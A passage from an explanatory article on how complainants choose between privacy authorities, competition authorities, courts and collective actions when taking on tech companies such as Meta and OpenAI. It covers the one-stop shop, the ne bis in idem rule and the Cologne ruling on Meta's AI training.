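| Stop a practice fast | A privacy authority willing to use urgent powers, or a competition authority if rivals are losing access | Italy banned ChatGPT 10 days after the data leak; Brazil ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp 52 days after a complaint | The result may be temporary, as with Meta's pause |
| Set a precedent | An ordinary lawsuit that can reach the Court of Justice, or an appeal over a regulator's decision | The Android Auto judgment helped the WhatsApp cases; the British appeal widened the meaning of "monitoring" | It takes years and can be lost |
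| Obtain money | A collective action, or a consumer authority that seeks refunds | Microsoft offered refunds within days of the Australian lawsuit; Clearview's American class action won a 23 per cent stake | Sums per person are often small |
| Force disclosure | A request for one's own data, followed by a lawsuit; a formal investigation for facts about the product | Austria's Supreme Court ordered Meta to give users full access to their data; the Canadian report revealed how OpenAI had filtered its training data | Canada took three years, and a data request reveals little about training |

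A complaint to a privacy authority cannot win compensation, because fines go to the state. An individual lawsuit can, but the amount rarely justifies the effort. In October 2026 an appeal court in Munich ordered Meta to pay two users €100 each over a data leak, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gigantisches Datenleck* (2026). Paying €100 each to a million people would come to €100 million, which explains the interest in collective actions. PYMNTS's *Court Allows Class Action Against Meta Over Facebook Data Breach* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Milan court allowed a consumer group to bring a collective action against Meta over scraped Facebook data.

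### What limits the choice

The one-stop shop sends most privacy complaints about a large technology company to its lead authority, wherever people file them. Many then end in a settlement. By September 2023 Ireland had concluded 1,097 cross-border complaints as lead authority and resolved 83 per cent of them "amicably", according to figures quoted by the campaign group Ekō. A settlement may satisfy the person who complained, but it sets no precedent and need not change anything for other users.

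Taking a complaint to a different kind of regulator does not always avoid an earlier ruling. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider whether a company has broken the GDPR. But it must first check whether a privacy authority or court has ruled on the conduct, and cannot contradict that ruling. If it has doubts, it must consult the privacy authority and wait for an answer, but it may proceed if none comes within a reasonable time. National courts also may not contradict the European Commission's decisions under the Digital Markets Act.

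The rule against punishing a company twice for the same facts (*ne bis in idem*) matters when complainants want fines. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over rigged diesel emissions tests. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion two years later, and that fine became final while Volkswagen was still contesting the Italian one. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the Italian fine could not stand if it punished the same facts, partly because the authorities had not coordinated. The danger for complainants is that a small fine becomes final first and blocks a large one.

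Groups that complain to several authorities about the same facts should therefore tell each one about the other complaints and ask them to coordinate. The rule covers only punishment, so it does not stop anyone from seeking an injunction or compensation as well as a fine.

A defeat can also do lasting damage. The losing side in a German court normally pays the court fees and the winner's legal costs up to a fixed scale. The Cologne ruling did more harm than that, because it led Hamburg to drop its own case and encouraged other developers. Fuchs said that if "even Meta" could rely on legitimate interest, many other companies probably could too, according to Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's highest court*. He still thought the training should stop and expected the Court of Justice to settle the question.

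That would require a full lawsuit. German law allows no further appeal in urgent proceedings, according to PwC Deutschland's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* (2025). The association was still considering a full lawsuit when it spoke to Computer Weekly, and no judgment in one appears to have followed. But it had little choice about its timing, since waiting for a full trial would have let the training go ahead.

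### Does forum choice favour the well funded?

Critics can object that only organisations with money and expertise can choose a forum well. noyb, for example, has a team of about 20 and 460 pending cases, and it considers court fees, processing times and the expertise of authorities and courts when deciding where to file. Someone with a single grievance is unlikely to know that Austria's authority has a six-month deadline or which courts are cheap. Companies can use the same methods, as the start-ups did when they complained about WhatsApp in Brazil.

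But money does not guarantee success, and people with little of it can still win. A complaint to a privacy authority is free, the two users in Munich won, and donations from about 5,400 supporting members help to fund noyb. Complainants mainly lack expertise, which organisations can provide to people who could not afford a lawyer. But these organisations choose their cases, and noyb prefers those that affect many people and are likely to succeed, so someone with an unusual problem may find no help.

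The usual reply is that companies choose their regulator too, by deciding where to open their European headquarters. Pesch writes that the Irish authority's friendliness towards companies attracts them to Ireland, and gives Apple and Intel as examples. But both companies opened there in the 1980s, long before the GDPR, and low taxes are a more likely reason. OpenAI is better evidence that location affects enforcement, because its Irish establishment moved the ChatGPT cases to Dublin, whatever the company's reasons for opening it.

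A company's choice of country determines the lead authority for nearly every later cross-border privacy complaint against it in the EU, while a complainant chooses a forum for only one case, and the one-stop shop can override that choice. Complainants have more control in courts near their homes and before national consumer authorities, because a company cannot move those cases by opening an office in Dublin. But lawsuits cost the most and consumer authorities can decline complaints, so people without an organisation's support benefit least.
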